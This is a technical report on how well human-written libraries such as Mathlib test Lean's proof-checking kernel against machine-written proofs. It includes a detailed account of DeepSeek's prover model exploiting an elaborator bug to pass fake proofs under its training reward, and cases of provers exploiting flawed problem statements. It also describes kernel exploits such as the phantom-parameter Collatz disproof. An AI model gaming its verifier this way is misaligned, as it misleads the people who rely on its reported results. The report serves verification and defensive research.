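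Contributors also have to satisfy human reviewers. The Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* suggests considering whether the material would naturally belong in a mathematics course or a research study group, and it calls for new code that is general and fits in with the rest of the library. Contributors are therefore expected to cite existing theorems and build on existing definitions, such as that of a group. When a proof cites a theorem, the kernel looks up the statement without rechecking the old proof, so looking up and applying known results is one of the most common things it does. Checking new data types is a smaller part of its work.

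*Structuring Definitions in Mathematical Libraries*, a survey with case studies from Mathlib, describes how library authors test new definitions by proving standard theorems about them, then discard the unwieldy ones. A definition that makes Lean unfold enormous terms is unlikely to pass this test, so few such definitions reach the kernel in the finished library.

Machine-written code has had trouble passing review. Mathlib's contribution guide says that, as of March 2026, such code fails to meet the library's standards "by a large margin". It also asks contributors to disclose any AI tools they used, because tools make different mistakes from humans and reviewers need to know which to look for. A later version of the Lean community's guide has a label for contributions that contain a lot of AI-written code. *MathlibLemma* describes a system that produced 1,506 machine-proved lemmas, and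 Mathlib has accepted a small selection of them.

*Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, by thequantummilkman, discusses a proposal from Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin for a separate library called "merely true", which could take AI-generated contributions that Mathlib's reviewers don't have time for. If such a library is built, Mathlib will still reflect human habits even when most new Lean code comes from machines.

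### Counting what is in the library

The Arena's page for Mathlib gives its size and each checker's running time and memory use. It has no breakdown by kernel feature, such as the number of nested types or the size of the largest numeral, but the export file contains the information needed to make one. In a discussion on Lean's Zulip forum, James Hanson explains that every node of every expression has its own entry and entries refer to one another by number. One small lemma about addition, exported with everything it depends on, takes up 572 lines.

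A script could read the file, count the entries of each kind, and find the largest number written out. It could also follow the references to compute the size and depth of each proof term. To find nested types, it would check each constructor's arguments for the new type inside some other type. Types that refer to each other would appear as a group declared together. Running the same script on a machine-written proof would give an estimate of each q_i to compare with the p_i from Mathlib.

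These counts would miss some of the kernel's work, because a short expression can make it compute an enormous number that appears nowhere in the file. Version 4.34.0 therefore limits each number the kernel computes to 128 megabytes, enough for more than 300 million decimal digits. Checking whether Mathlib ever comes close to this limit would require a kernel that logs its computations.

For now, incomplete checkers give a rough idea of which features people use. Several checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena support only part of Lean's logic and decline anything else. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes one that accepts all 54,475 declarations in `Init`, the basic part of Lean's core library, though it ran out of time on that test in the latest round. If the description is right, this unfinished kernel supports every feature those declarations use, and people presumably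 wrote most of them.

A better comparison is the checker con-leche, which accepts all of Mathlib but declines the export of Cedar, a Lean model of Amazon's language for access rules. Cedar must therefore contain something that con-leche doesn't support and that Mathlib lacks, even though Mathlib's export is about seven times as large. The checker lean4lean also accepts Mathlib, yet it wrongly rejects seven of the Arena's valid tests. So even for valid proofs, Mathlib doesn't cover everything that people and programs send to a checker.

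Huch (2025), in *Size of lean/mathlib*, lists eight proof assistants with more than a million lines of formal proof, including Rocq and Isabelle, and proposes comparing them by counting keywords such as `def` and `inductive` in the source. This measures what people have written well, but it leaves out everything that software generates, so it would be a poor guide to what a kernel checks.

Rocq projects can set their own rules. Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about concurrent programs, has its own conventions for naming and for laying out long tactics. A collection of such projects may be more varied than Mathlib, which has one set of reviewers, but the people who write them still use the standard commands and want proofs that work. Isabelle's kernel has no special machinery for nested types, so its library cannot test such machinery. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* acknowledges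 that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

### Accepting good proofs and rejecting bad ones

A finished library tests whether a checker accepts valid proofs, but doesn't test for soundness bugs, which let a checker accept invalid ones. For example, a program that accepted everything it read would be right about every theorem in the Mathlib export.

In Hill's 2025 discussion of negative tests, Julian Berman described trying rpylean, a checker he and Hill were writing in Python, on the tests that came with nanoda. When they made all the functions that check declarations do nothing, only two tests failed. Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda, replied that some of the tests depended on nanoda's list of permitted axioms and that others may have lost their faulty parts during export, so the result probably exaggerates how weak the tests were. Even so, Mathlib would have been no better at exposing the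 missing checks.

The 3/n bound limits how often human inputs lead to a wrongful acceptance. That rate can be low simply because people rarely send the kernel an invalid proof, even if the kernel accepts every invalid proof it receives. Suppose that one human input in 1,000 is invalid (an invented figure). A record of 300,000 inputs then contains only 300 invalid proofs. If the kernel rejected all 300, the 95 percent bound on its chance of accepting an invalid proof would be 1 in 100. Now suppose that half of the inputs from a search program are invalid. Even if they were the same kinds of invalid proof that people send, the bound on wrongful acceptances would be 1 in 200 inputs, compared with the 1 in 100,000 that 3/n gives for human inputs.

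People make many mistakes while writing proofs, but the elaborator catches most of them before they reach the kernel. Mathlib keeps only the finished proofs, so it has no record of how many bad proofs the kernel has rejected or what was wrong with them.

Valid proofs can expose some kernel faults but not others. If a kernel computed 7 × 8 as 54, it would reject the true statement that 7 × 8 = 56, and somebody would soon complain. The same error would also let it accept the false statement that 7 × 8 = 54, so an ordinary proof can expose a fault that threatens soundness. In the Arena, for example, a Java checker called tenet-jvm fails a pair of tests about binary logarithms, rejecting the valid proof and accepting the invalid one. It accepts all of Mathlib, though, so nothing there triggers the error. A missing check never makes the kernel reject anything, so no library of valid proofs will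 expose it, however large.

The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-imax-prop"* shows how a faulty check can go unnoticed. Lean arranges types in numbered levels, and statements belong to level 0, called `Prop`. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so the kernel must not let anyone extract data from a proof. Otherwise one proof could hold `true` and another `false`, and because the proofs are equal, `true` would equal `false`, which is a contradiction.

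The test declares a type at level `imax 1 0`. Since `imax a b` is 0 when b is 0 and otherwise the larger of a and b, this level equals 0. Version 4.28.0 of the official kernel checked for a literal 0, so it did not recognize the type as a statement and let the test extract a value from its proofs. It therefore accepted a proof of `False` that takes up 321 lines of export and uses no axioms. People declaring a statement in Mathlib write `Prop`, and Mathlib has a linter that looks for structures that ought to be in `Prop`. The faulty check and the correct one give the same result when a type is declared with `Prop`.

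An independent checker can reveal that another checker is missing a check if the library contains a proof that the missing check would have rejected. In the Arena's latest round, 25 of 36 checkers accepted Mathlib. Two rejected it, and the others declined it, crashed or ran out of time. Several of the 25 are versions of the same program, and related checkers may share faults. Even so, all 25 would have had to accept any bogus proof in Mathlib, so their agreement is good evidence that none of its theorems was accepted because of a kernel bug.

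### The Arena as a test suite

The Arena runs both the stable release and a nightly build of Lean's official kernel on Mathlib, so a change that breaks ordinary proofs should show up quickly. Mathlib is also a demanding test of the shortcuts in new checkers. The fastest checker in the latest round, nano-lean, checks Mathlib in 63 seconds, about 32 times faster than the official kernel. A caching error that made equal terms look different would have many chances to cause a visible failure in 112 million lines, but one that made different terms look equal could easily go unnoticed.

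The Arena's invalid proofs are meant to catch errors of the second sort. Breitner opened it in January 2026, and by late February it had five checkers and had helped uncover faults in the two established independent checkers. It now has 277 tests: the 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 corner cases with no agreed answer. Checkers that wrongly accept an invalid proof rank below those that don't, regardless of speed. De Moura reports that Lean's developers added tests for the July exploit and a related case.

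tenet-jvm, nanoclo and rpylean all accept the whole of Mathlib but also accept some invalid proofs, which testing on Mathlib alone would not have revealed. nanoclo accepts two of the 97, and rpylean, now much further along than in 2025, accepts four. One of rpylean's four, `const-level-arity`, appears to concern a reference to a declaration with the wrong number of level arguments. Bailey had included that mistake in a list of suggested tests in Hill's discussion more than a year earlier.

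The suite can test only for faults that somebody has already found or thought of. To find more, Breitner wrote a small kernel called mini and offered a drink to anyone who finds a hole in it, reasoning that every hole points to a missing test. It can also be hard to decide what the correct result of a test is. When nanoda accepted a "theorem" whose type wasn't a statement, Breitner admitted that the Arena had little to use as a specification apart from the official kernel. If the official kernel has a fault that nobody has noticed, the Arena may have no test for it, and a checker that correctly gave a different result might even appear to be wrong.

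## What automated provers have been seen to submit

The output of automated provers doesn't have to satisfy reviewers, but how much of Lean's kernel it can reach depends on where it enters Lean.

| Producer | What it hands to Lean | What can reach the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step tactic search | One tactic at a time, for an open goal | Terms that existing tactics build |
| Language model writing whole proofs | The text of a proof, or of a complete file | Whatever the elaborator makes of that text |
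| Classical solver | A certificate, which a tactic turns into a proof | Long, repetitive terms and large computations |
| Agent free to write metaprograms | Source that contains its own code | Any declaration that the kernel can read |

A step-by-step prover proposes a tactic, Lean runs it, and the prover looks at the remaining goals before proposing another. The kernel checks only the finished proof, so the many dead ends never test it. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its prover, lists a rival with a search budget of 256 × 32 × 600 per problem, or about 4.9 million candidate steps. The terms that reach the kernel come from tactics that people also use.

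DeepSeek's prover is a language model that writes the whole proof at once. In its largest tests it made 8,192 attempts at each problem, or about two million candidate proofs for the 244 test problems of miniF2F, a standard set of competition questions. A model that may write only the part of the file after the theorem statement has little chance to declare a data type, but one that may write the whole file can declare types, change Lean's options and define metaprograms, because Lean keeps all of these in the same source files as proofs.

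In *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a discussion Jiang (2025) started on Lean's Zulip forum, David Xu gave the example of a short file that redefined the notation `Real.sqrt` as the function that returns its input. Lean then accepted a proof that 2 equals its own square root. The kernel was correct to accept it, because the redefinition had turned the statement into 2 = 2. SafeVerify, a tool that compares a submission with a trusted copy of the statement, rejected the file.

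Classical solvers are older programs that decide whether a set of logical constraints can all be true at once. Some return a certificate that a tactic translates into a Lean proof, as happened with many of the implications in the Equational Theories Project. Lean also has its own solver-style tactic, `grind`, which produces an ordinary proof term. Lean FRO (2026), the organization that develops Lean, describes `grind` as a virtual whiteboard on which cooperating procedures write facts, merge equal terms and split into cases. Solvers don't define new data types, so their proofs should mostly test how a kernel handles long terms and heavy arithmetic.

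An agent that writes metaprograms can bypass the elaborator, and the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture required doing so. Provers that can write only ordinary source code are more likely to strain a kernel with large or deep terms, large numbers, and unusual combinations of familiar features.

### How machine-written proofs differ

*Lean Census* (2026) compares AI-generated Lean libraries with human-written ones such as Mathlib, CSLib (computer science) and PhysLib (physics). An inline claim is an intermediate fact stated and proved inside a larger proof, usually with the keyword `have`.

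| Measure | Human-written libraries | AI-generated libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Median proof length in tokens | 10 to 17 | 22 to 49 |
| Inline claims per theorem | 0.21 to 0.64 | 0.81 to 3.22 |
| Theorems with an inline claim | 10 to 21 percent | a quarter to a half |
| New facts per 100 tactic steps | 6 to 8 | 12 to 21 |
| Tactic steps per declaration | 4.6 to 8.5 | 6.8 to 15.8 |

Atlas, an AI-generated library of 1.8 million lines, has about 21 lines per declaration, compared with nine in Mathlib. This gap in length runs through the whole distribution, so a few very long proofs don't explain it. Unused filler doesn't explain it either, because in both libraries the theorems that other declarations use have more inline claims on average than the rest. Mathlib's theorems average 0.28 inline claims if something else uses them and 0.09 if nothing does, while the averages for Atlas are 3.47 and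 2.17.

The kernel handles an inline claim routinely, checking that its proof has the stated type, much as it does for a theorem. Suppose we divide all inputs into theorems with an inline claim and theorems without one. Theorems with an inline claim make up at most half of any AI-generated library and at least a tenth of any human-written one, so they are at most five times as common in AI-generated libraries as in human-written ones. By Bishop and Povyakalo's method, 300,000 clean human proofs would still limit wrongful acceptances to about 1 in 20,000 machine proofs, compared with 1 in 100,000 human ones. This difference is no great worry, but the division is very coarse, and a finer one might show a much larger difference.

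Token counts also measure the source text, whereas the kernel checks the proof term generated from it. A single call to a powerful tactic may produce a much larger term than a page of small steps. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) starts from the intuition that AI-generated proofs are unnaturally large and considers how to measure this fairly. It calls for controlling for how Lean compiled the proofs and which tactics generated them. It also calls for a baseline, such as the variation within a reference library or the size of the same proof in "cut-free" form, with its intermediate lemmas eliminated.

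*Studying proof data with proof theory* surveys earlier work with mixed results on the length of machine-written proofs. The first language-model prover for Lean produced shorter proofs and smaller proof terms than Mathlib's own in more than a third of cases. But a system called ProofOptimizer more than halves the length of proofs on competition benchmarks, so much of that length must be padding.

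Some of the padding is easy to see. In Jiang's thread, Floris van Doorn posted an excerpt from one of DeepSeek's proofs that proves the same three facts about p, q and r three times within a dozen lines. Such repetition gives the kernel unnecessary work but hardly tests it. Van Doorn was still impressed, because some earlier models had seemed to have learned only to supply "2 useful arguments to nlinarith", a tactic for proving inequalities.

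Other habits of automated provers make the checker do more computation. One of DeepSeek's released proofs counts the numbers below 1,000 that have exactly three divisors. There are 11, the squares of the primes up to 31. A person would probably use that observation, but the model's proof used `rfl`, which made Lean count them by brute computation. RexWang, who rechecked the proof, reported that the check took minutes and about 17.8 gigabytes of memory. It ran out of memory on Xu's 16-gigabyte laptop, and GasStationManager, the developer of SafeVerify, had to move it to a larger machine before the proof passed.

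The released files could also include a line that switches off Lean's limit on the work spent on a declaration. When Xu removed that line from one file while browsing, the proof timed out. Machine proofs can therefore require more work per declaration than Mathlib's rules usually allow.

Running out of memory normally stops a check without producing a false theorem, but a checker that mishandles a memory shortage could carry on with corrupted data. According to de Moura, the strict mode of `lake check` guards against this by running a version of the official kernel whose memory allocator aborts when it detects corruption.

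### Millions of lines at a time

The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture grew by about 25,000 lines per work-year. At that pace, Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would have taken 520 work-years. The repository for the general Courtade–Kumar theorem, a result in information theory, has more than 50 million lines by de Moura's count and would have taken more than 2,000 work-years. Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, has over 3 million lines and is already larger than Mathlib. People in the Lean community are proposing libraries of more than a billion lines.

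Just compiling such a development is hard. Xena reports that Anthropic asked the blog's author to look at the Fermat code, but the author's machine quickly ran out of memory. The author declined to make any claim about the proof until it compiled, which it did after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Independent checking is harder still, and for now it is hardest for the proofs that people are least able to read. If the Courtade–Kumar repository expands on export at the same rate as Mathlib, its export file will be about 120 gigabytes. The official kernel might check it in half a day of processor time, so speed alone may not be the obstacle, but a checker also has to read the file and hold what it needs in memory. De Moura says the current approach to external kernels doesn't scale to developments of this size. Developments this large need a compact binary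 format and a way to recheck only what has changed.

A large machine-written project may also need thousands of lines of new definitions, so the kernel receives machine-written definitions as well as proofs. The company Axiom used Tau Ceti for its formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. According to Xena, the file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that matter. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. The strongest evidence that these definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem.

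### The theorem that DeepSeek's prover never proved

DeepSeek trained its prover with a reward of 1 if Lean verified a proof and 0 otherwise. The main model has 671 billion parameters, and a smaller one has 7 billion. At its release in April 2025, the large model had solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a set taken from a hard undergraduate mathematics competition. The small model had solved 13 that the large one had not.

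*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* presented those 13 as an unexpected discovery. The small model often used `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that converts the size of a set to a natural number, and a related lemma, neither of which the large model ever used. The paper described this as a technique brought out by reinforcement learning (training by reward) and gave two examples in an appendix.

On May 1, a day after Jiang opened the thread, Wang Jingting pointed out that both examples used the tactic `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing of substance. Jason Rute agreed that they looked wrong, since one of them left most of its assumptions unused. `apply?` searches the library for a theorem that fits the goal and prints suggestions. If no suggestion proves the goal, it closes the goal with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean should then warn that the declaration uses `sorry`, but DeepSeek's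 checks had not flagged either proof.

The thread spent the rest of the day on wrong leads, including the program that passes code to Lean and a cap on how many messages an editor displays. Thomas Zhu at first thought that several unrelated bugs had coincided. By the next morning Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, had reduced the problem to a few lines, which Kim Morrison simplified to this:

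```lean
theorem f : False := by
  have := Type _
  apply?
```

Lean 4.9.0, which DeepSeek used, processed this "proof" of `False` without an error or a warning. The second line uses a type at an unspecified level of Lean's hierarchy. The statement of `f` has no such level, so Lean should have reported an "invalid occurrence of universe level". `Cardinal.toNat` leaves a level unspecified in the same way, which explains why the small model kept using it.

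Zhu traced what happened to the message. Lean labels some placeholders "synthetic" to indicate that the code that inserted them has already reported an error, and it suppresses later messages containing them to avoid reporting the same error twice. `apply?` inserted a synthetic placeholder without reporting anything. Lean then raised the universe error but suppressed its message because it contained the placeholder. The error still made Lean stop processing the theorem before the step that would have warned about `sorry` and sent the theorem to the kernel. The user therefore saw no error or warning, even though Lean had not accepted the theorem.

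The kernel never received `f`, so this was not a soundness bug. Any later proof that cited `f` failed because the name was unknown. Morrison called it a user-interface bug, present in versions up to 4.12.0. Version 4.13.0 postponed the universe check, which let the warning appear. Zhu then found a variant that still worked in the then-current release, and Lean's developers fixed it for version 4.20.0.

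Several standard checks missed the trick. A full build of the project succeeded. lean4checker, which replays stored declarations through the kernel, also reported success because there was no declaration to replay. Asking Lean for the theorem's axioms would have exposed the trick, but only by producing an error that the theorem was unknown. The clearest result came from a tool that Rob Lewis had written to grade students' homework, which reported "Declaration not found in submission".

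Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, counted at least three bad proofs: the two in the appendix and one among the released solutions to miniF2F. GasStationManager ran SafeVerify on those 439 solutions and found no others. George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, checked the large model's 49 proofs in June, and all passed. The official total became 47 because faulty statements made two of the problems too easy.

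DeepSeek's revised paper admits that the small model used the bug to pass several Putnam problems, but says that the large model's outputs don't show this behavior. GasStationManager doubted the claim about the large model. The bad miniF2F proof had disappeared from the released files, and a count of problems solved by the large model had dropped from 18 to 17, which suggests that the large model wrote the proof.

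The bad proofs were rare on miniF2F, at one in 439, and more common among the Putnam problems that only the small model appeared to solve. This fits the earlier calculation, in which exploits make up a larger share of accepted proofs as genuine proofs become harder to find. The exploit was also harder to find than it looks, because in Lean 4.9.0 a bare `apply?` on a false goal still produced the warning. The model had to combine it with something that disturbed the universe levels.

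People constantly use `apply?` to get suggestions, then paste one into the proof and delete the call. A finished human proof has little reason to contain a failed `apply?`, let alone one next to a stray universe level, and Zhu knew of no earlier report of the bug. DeepSeek's model submitted this combination as a final answer, without using metaprogramming or being asked to look for a fault. Human use was a poor guide to machine use here, even though both involved writing ordinary source code. However, the failure was in the elaborator and DeepSeek's own checks, so it is not direct evidence of how often ordinary search will get an invalid proof past a kernel.

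### Other faults that provers found unasked

DeepSeek's prover also used flaws in problem statements to complete proofs. A thread in the Zulip Chat Archive discusses an incorrectly formalized miniF2F problem that the model solved with `exfalso`. This tactic replaces the goal with `False`, so the proof succeeds only if the assumptions contradict one another. The revised DeepSeek paper describes a similar case from CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. Rute recalled an older example in which the prover Graph2Tac relied on an axiom stating `False` that its developers had forgotten to exclude.

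In all of these cases the kernel worked correctly, and it would have given the same result if a person had submitted the proof. *ProofGate*, a set of tests for published prover results, checks separately whether the proof is genuine, whether the formal statement matches the intended one, and whether the problem is vacuous because its assumptions can never hold. A single success rate does not distinguish between these failures.

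De Moura remarked in March 2026 that companies' systems sometimes cheat to get their proofs accepted, so DeepSeek's experience was probably not an isolated case. The remark doesn't give a rate, and cheating could mean anything from using a contradictory assumption to exploiting a kernel bug, so it isn't evidence that training runs have been finding kernel bugs.

GasStationManager expected any model trained by reinforcement learning to use whatever exploits it found. The advice in Rute's thread was therefore to use the safest available checks during training, even if they slowed it down, because fixing a model afterwards would be harder. DeepSeek's previous prover had relied on Lean's warning messages, and Huajian Xin, who worked on that prover, thought the new one did too.

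In a May 2025 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, Rute argued that shared standards for checking would leave little to worry about except an ingenious exploit such as "a true bug in the actual kernel". Comparator now supplies most of what Rute asked for, and it would catch the DeepSeek trick because it has to find the theorem before checking it. An exploit of the kind Rute had described was found in July 2026.

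### A bet on the next false proof

Two specialists have since bet $256 on whether a flawed AI proof will get past both the software and the experts. One is a formal-methods researcher with a background in security, and the other writes and reviews Lean metaprograms for the Mathlib Initiative. The researcher wins if, within a year of the bet's announcement in 2026, somebody publishes a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it, and it takes at least 48 hours for anyone to find the flaw. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a subtle error in the statement. The loser pays a charity of the winner's choice.

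The researcher argues that companies have strong financial reasons to train models on theorem proving, and that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. OpenAI has reported soundness bugs to Lean's developers, but the researcher isn't sure whether its systems were looking for them or found some while trying to earn reward. Experts may not quickly catch a proof that exploits such a bug, because code can be very hard to read and attackers have often used weaknesses that nobody thought to guard against, including the physics of memory chips.

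The metaprogrammer accepts much of this and expects both more soundness bugs and more cheating, but disagrees about how well an exploit can hide. In Lean, an investigator can print a suspicious declaration, trace its origin, or load its export file into a fresh process and test it there without running the submitted code. Exploits tend to break under such checks, as the Collatz exploit does when someone writes it out as ordinary source. Code that tampers with Lean's internals also has to call a fairly small number of distinctive functions, which a reviewer can search for.

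This is persuasive for a short file. But the metaprogrammer concedes that a small exploit inside an enormous proof is "a completely different story", and enormous proofs already exist. Experts examining a 50-million-line submission might spend their first 48 hours finding a machine that could compile it, so the researcher could win with a flaw that wasn't particularly subtle.

The researcher could win without finding a kernel bug, since a misleading definition would be enough. A win for the metaprogrammer would be just as hard to interpret, because only flaws that somebody finds count. If a false proof fooled everyone for the whole year, the metaprogrammer would still win.

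## Which kernel features have failed and what input reaches each

The public record of kernel bugs can show which parts of a kernel have failed and what input exposed them, but it gives no failure rate for any source of proofs. It resembles a medical case series, a collection of reports on individual patients. A case series shows that a condition occurs and what it looks like, but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many people went unexamined.

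Between July 22 and August 21, 2026, Lean's developers released fixes for at least nine faults that could make the official kernel give a wrong answer. The table sorts eight of them by what keeps people from triggering them. It omits a soundness fault in the module system and a possible one in the handling of free variables, because the release notes barely describe them. Neither of these two affects Comparator.

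| Feature | What went wrong | Why people don't get there | Comparator affected? | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested inductive types with a phantom parameter | The kernel left one argument unchecked | The elaborator blocks it | Yes | 4.32.2 |
| Opaque declarations | The kernel allowed a value with a free variable | The elaborator blocks it | No | 4.32.1 |
| Universe levels that reduce to `Prop` | The kernel recognized only a literal 0 | Nobody needs it | Yes | 4.33.0 |
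| Internal names | User names could clash with the kernel's own | Nobody needs it | No | 4.33.0 |
| Projections from terms whose type is stuck | The kernel treated an undecided case as safe | Nobody needs it | Yes | 4.33.1 |
| Reference counts | A 32-bit counter could overflow | It takes extreme size | Not stated | 4.33.1 |
| Big-number arithmetic | Old versions of the GMP library had bugs | It takes unusual numbers | Not stated | 4.33.1 |
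| Cached equality tests | Answers depended on earlier questions | It takes an unnatural order of queries | Yes | 4.33.1 |

The Lean Language Reference classifies the faults fixed up to version 4.33.0 by whether they affect Comparator. The "yes" for the stuck types and the cached tests is inferred from the Lean Kernel Arena, which stores exploits of both as export files.

Ordinary source code is not known to reach any of the eight failed features. De Moura writes that only metaprogramming can reach the phantom parameters, universe levels and internal names, and the release notes for 4.32.1 describe a malicious metaprogram that reaches the opaque declarations. According to the Lean Language Reference, the stuck types, cached tests and reference counts all need deliberately constructed input. It is less clear what input reaches the GMP faults, because the release notes mention only "corner cases".

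Nobody seems to have published a history of when each fault entered the kernel. Version 4.28.0, which the Arena still runs for comparison, accepts the tests for phantom parameters, universe levels and cached equality. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) lists every Lean 4 version up to 4.31.0 as affected by the phantom-parameter fault, but the range is slightly longer because the fix came in 4.32.2. People were using early builds of Lean 4 in January 2021, so the check for phantom parameters may have been missing for more than five years.

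### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Kumar's file contained a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture that used a fault in how the kernel handles nested inductive types. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1.

A phantom parameter is a parameter of a type that none of the type's constructors store. Here is a harmless example:

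```lean
inductive Tagged (α : Type) (n : Nat)
  | mk : α → Tagged α n
```

Members of `Tagged String 5` and `Tagged String 7` each hold one string. The number only keeps the two types apart. Programmers use such labels, for example, to keep lengths in meters separate from lengths in feet.

Now suppose that someone puts trees inside this container:

```lean
inductive Tree
  | leaf : Tree
  | node : Tagged Tree 5 → Tree
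```

`Tree` appears inside `Tagged`, so this is a nested inductive type. The kernel makes its temporary copy of the container with `Tree` in place of α and 5 in place of n, which comes to roughly this:

```lean
inductive TaggedTree
  | mk : Tree → TaggedTree
```

The 5 has disappeared because the only constructor did not use it. The kernel type-checked `Tree` and the copy, then translated the result back into terms of the original `Tagged`. This put the 5, which the kernel had never checked, back into the type of `node` in the accepted declaration.

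A 5 in that position is harmless, but Kumar's file had an expression there that breaks the typing rules. The expression took a field out of a structure, an operation called projection, but used the projection for one structure on a value of an unrelated structure. The rest of the kernel relies on everything in the environment being well typed, so with this expression present it could treat a value of one type as a value of another, which led to a proof of `False`. The file also depended on two different expressions having the same hash, a short number that the kernel uses to compare expressions quickly.

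The elaborator would have stopped the declaration and given an error message to anyone who typed the bad projection, because it type-checks the constructor as the user wrote it, before the kernel makes its copy. The argument is still in place at that stage, so the elaborator compares it with the type that `Tagged` expects. It does this partly because it needs the types of the parts a user has written to work out the parts the user has left out.

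Lean's own safeguards didn't help once the declaration had bypassed the elaborator. In a separate demonstration, Brossard proved 0 = 1 in Lean 4.31.0. Lean accepted the proof at its strictest trust setting and listed no axioms. Replaying the proof with leanchecker didn't expose the problem either, because leanchecker reruns the same kernel.

The independent checker nanoda did check the argument that the official kernel skipped, but its rule for projections failed to compare the structure named in the projection with the type of the value. It therefore accepted the bad expression as well typed. Jeremy Chen had reported this fault, and it was fixed a week before the Lean bug became known, but the version that accepted the Collatz file predated the fix.

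It is suspicious that one file defeated two checkers through unrelated faults. According to de Moura, Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner hypothesizes that models had just become strong enough to find faults like these. The third well-known checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because its code for inductive types was ported from the official code.

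Lean's fix makes the kernel type-check these arguments. Some people proposed restricting metaprogramming instead, so that nobody could submit such a declaration. De Moura rejected this because an attacker can also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the program's memory, and both bypass the elaborator. The Arena now has a regression test built from the original exploit, Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*. Its export is about 1,100 lines long, around a hundred-thousandth the size of the Mathlib export, which never exposed the missing check.

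### Terms the elaborator keeps out

An opaque declaration introduces a constant whose value the kernel checks once and never unfolds. The value must be closed, meaning it introduces every variable it uses. Without that rule, someone could assume a proof of `False` under the name h and then offer h as the proof. The kernel enforced the rule for definitions and theorems but not for opaque declarations, as OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72711* describes.

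Elaborators use free variables while building a term but bind them before passing it to the kernel, so a person writing ordinary source cannot leave one in. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found the missing check with the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. The notes add that a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

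The elaborator also blocks some declarations that appear harmless. Lean's *Test "corner-cases/proj-maybe-prop"* contains a structure that is a proposition at universe level 0 and ordinary data at every other level. Lean's `inductive` command rejects it, but the kernel accepts it. The test's description gives an argument that accepting it is sound at every level, and the Arena allows a checker to accept or reject it. Human-written source cannot test the kernel on this declaration because the elaborator always rejects it.

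A metaprogram can also give the kernel an object that isn't a valid term. The metaprogram in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) constructed a "natural number" with a malformed representation in memory. The kernel's built-in routines gave contradictory results when comparing it with another number, which allowed a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The proof passed lean4checker and SafeVerify but not Comparator, because exporting the malformed number turned it into the ordinary number 4,294,967,296.

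It's debatable whether that counts as a kernel bug, and Hanson wasn't sure. Henrik Böving, who works on Comparator, replied that the kernel relies on its objects coming from the safe part of the language and can't guard every use of a memory address. On that view, the defense is never to load an untrusted object into memory. That's reasonable, but it makes the number of kernel bugs depend on what one considers the kernel's job.

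### Declarations nobody needs

Two of the eight faults concern the rule against extracting data from a proof. To enforce this rule, the kernel must check whether each type is a proposition.

According to the Lean Kernel Arena, the exploit of the universe-level fault uses two spellings of the same type. The kernel treats the type as a proposition under one spelling, so all its proofs count as equal, and as ordinary data under the other, so it allows a projection. People who want a proposition write `Prop`, so they don't use the second spelling.

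To check whether a term is a proposition, the kernel computes its type and checks whether the result is `Prop`. With a stuck type, the computation stops before it reaches any universe level, for instance because it depends on a value that isn't known yet. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) explains that the kernel then treated the term as a non-proposition, when it should have rejected it as ill-formed. This again made it possible to extract data from a proof.

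The developers had to make the correction twice because the code for inductive types contained its own copy of the old check. nanoda also accepted the bogus proof, which suggests that this mistake is easy to make. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean doesn't have the bug.

Two Lean tests exploit the mistake in different ways. *Test "proj-of-subst-prop"* uses a substitution that leaves a type with a stuck level, then extracts the data with a projection. *Test "rec-of-subst-prop"* reaches a contradiction without any projection, so a guard on projections alone would not have stopped it. Requiring the computation to end in a universe level rules out both.

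Mathematicians define types whose level depends on a parameter, and Mathlib contains many of them. But they don't define types whose status as a proposition changes after a substitution, because doing so would serve no mathematical purpose. The clash over names containing `_nested` belongs in the same category, since mathematicians have no mathematical reason to trigger it either.

### Extreme sizes

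Lean's runtime, which manages memory for Lean programs, counts the references to each object and frees the object's memory when the count reaches zero. The count had 32 bits, so enough references would make it overflow, and the runtime could then free an object still in use. According to the release notes, this was possible on machines with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory and could lead to a proof of `False`. The figure is consistent with a signed counter, which overflows after about 2.1 billion references. At eight bytes each, they would fill about 17 gigabytes.

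Few people would write a proof with billions of references to one object, but machines might come closer to that number. DeepSeek's brute-force proof about numbers with three divisors took about 17.8 gigabytes to check. That memory presumably held many different objects, so the proof was probably far from causing an overflow. Still, size is the only barrier in the table that an automated prover could cross without using metaprogramming or trying to find a fault.

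A search described in kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* found a separate buffer overflow in Lean's runtime that affected every version of Lean up to that time. It surfaced during tests of a Lean file-compression program whose verified code had no memory faults. Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime, such as nanoda, avoid both problems.

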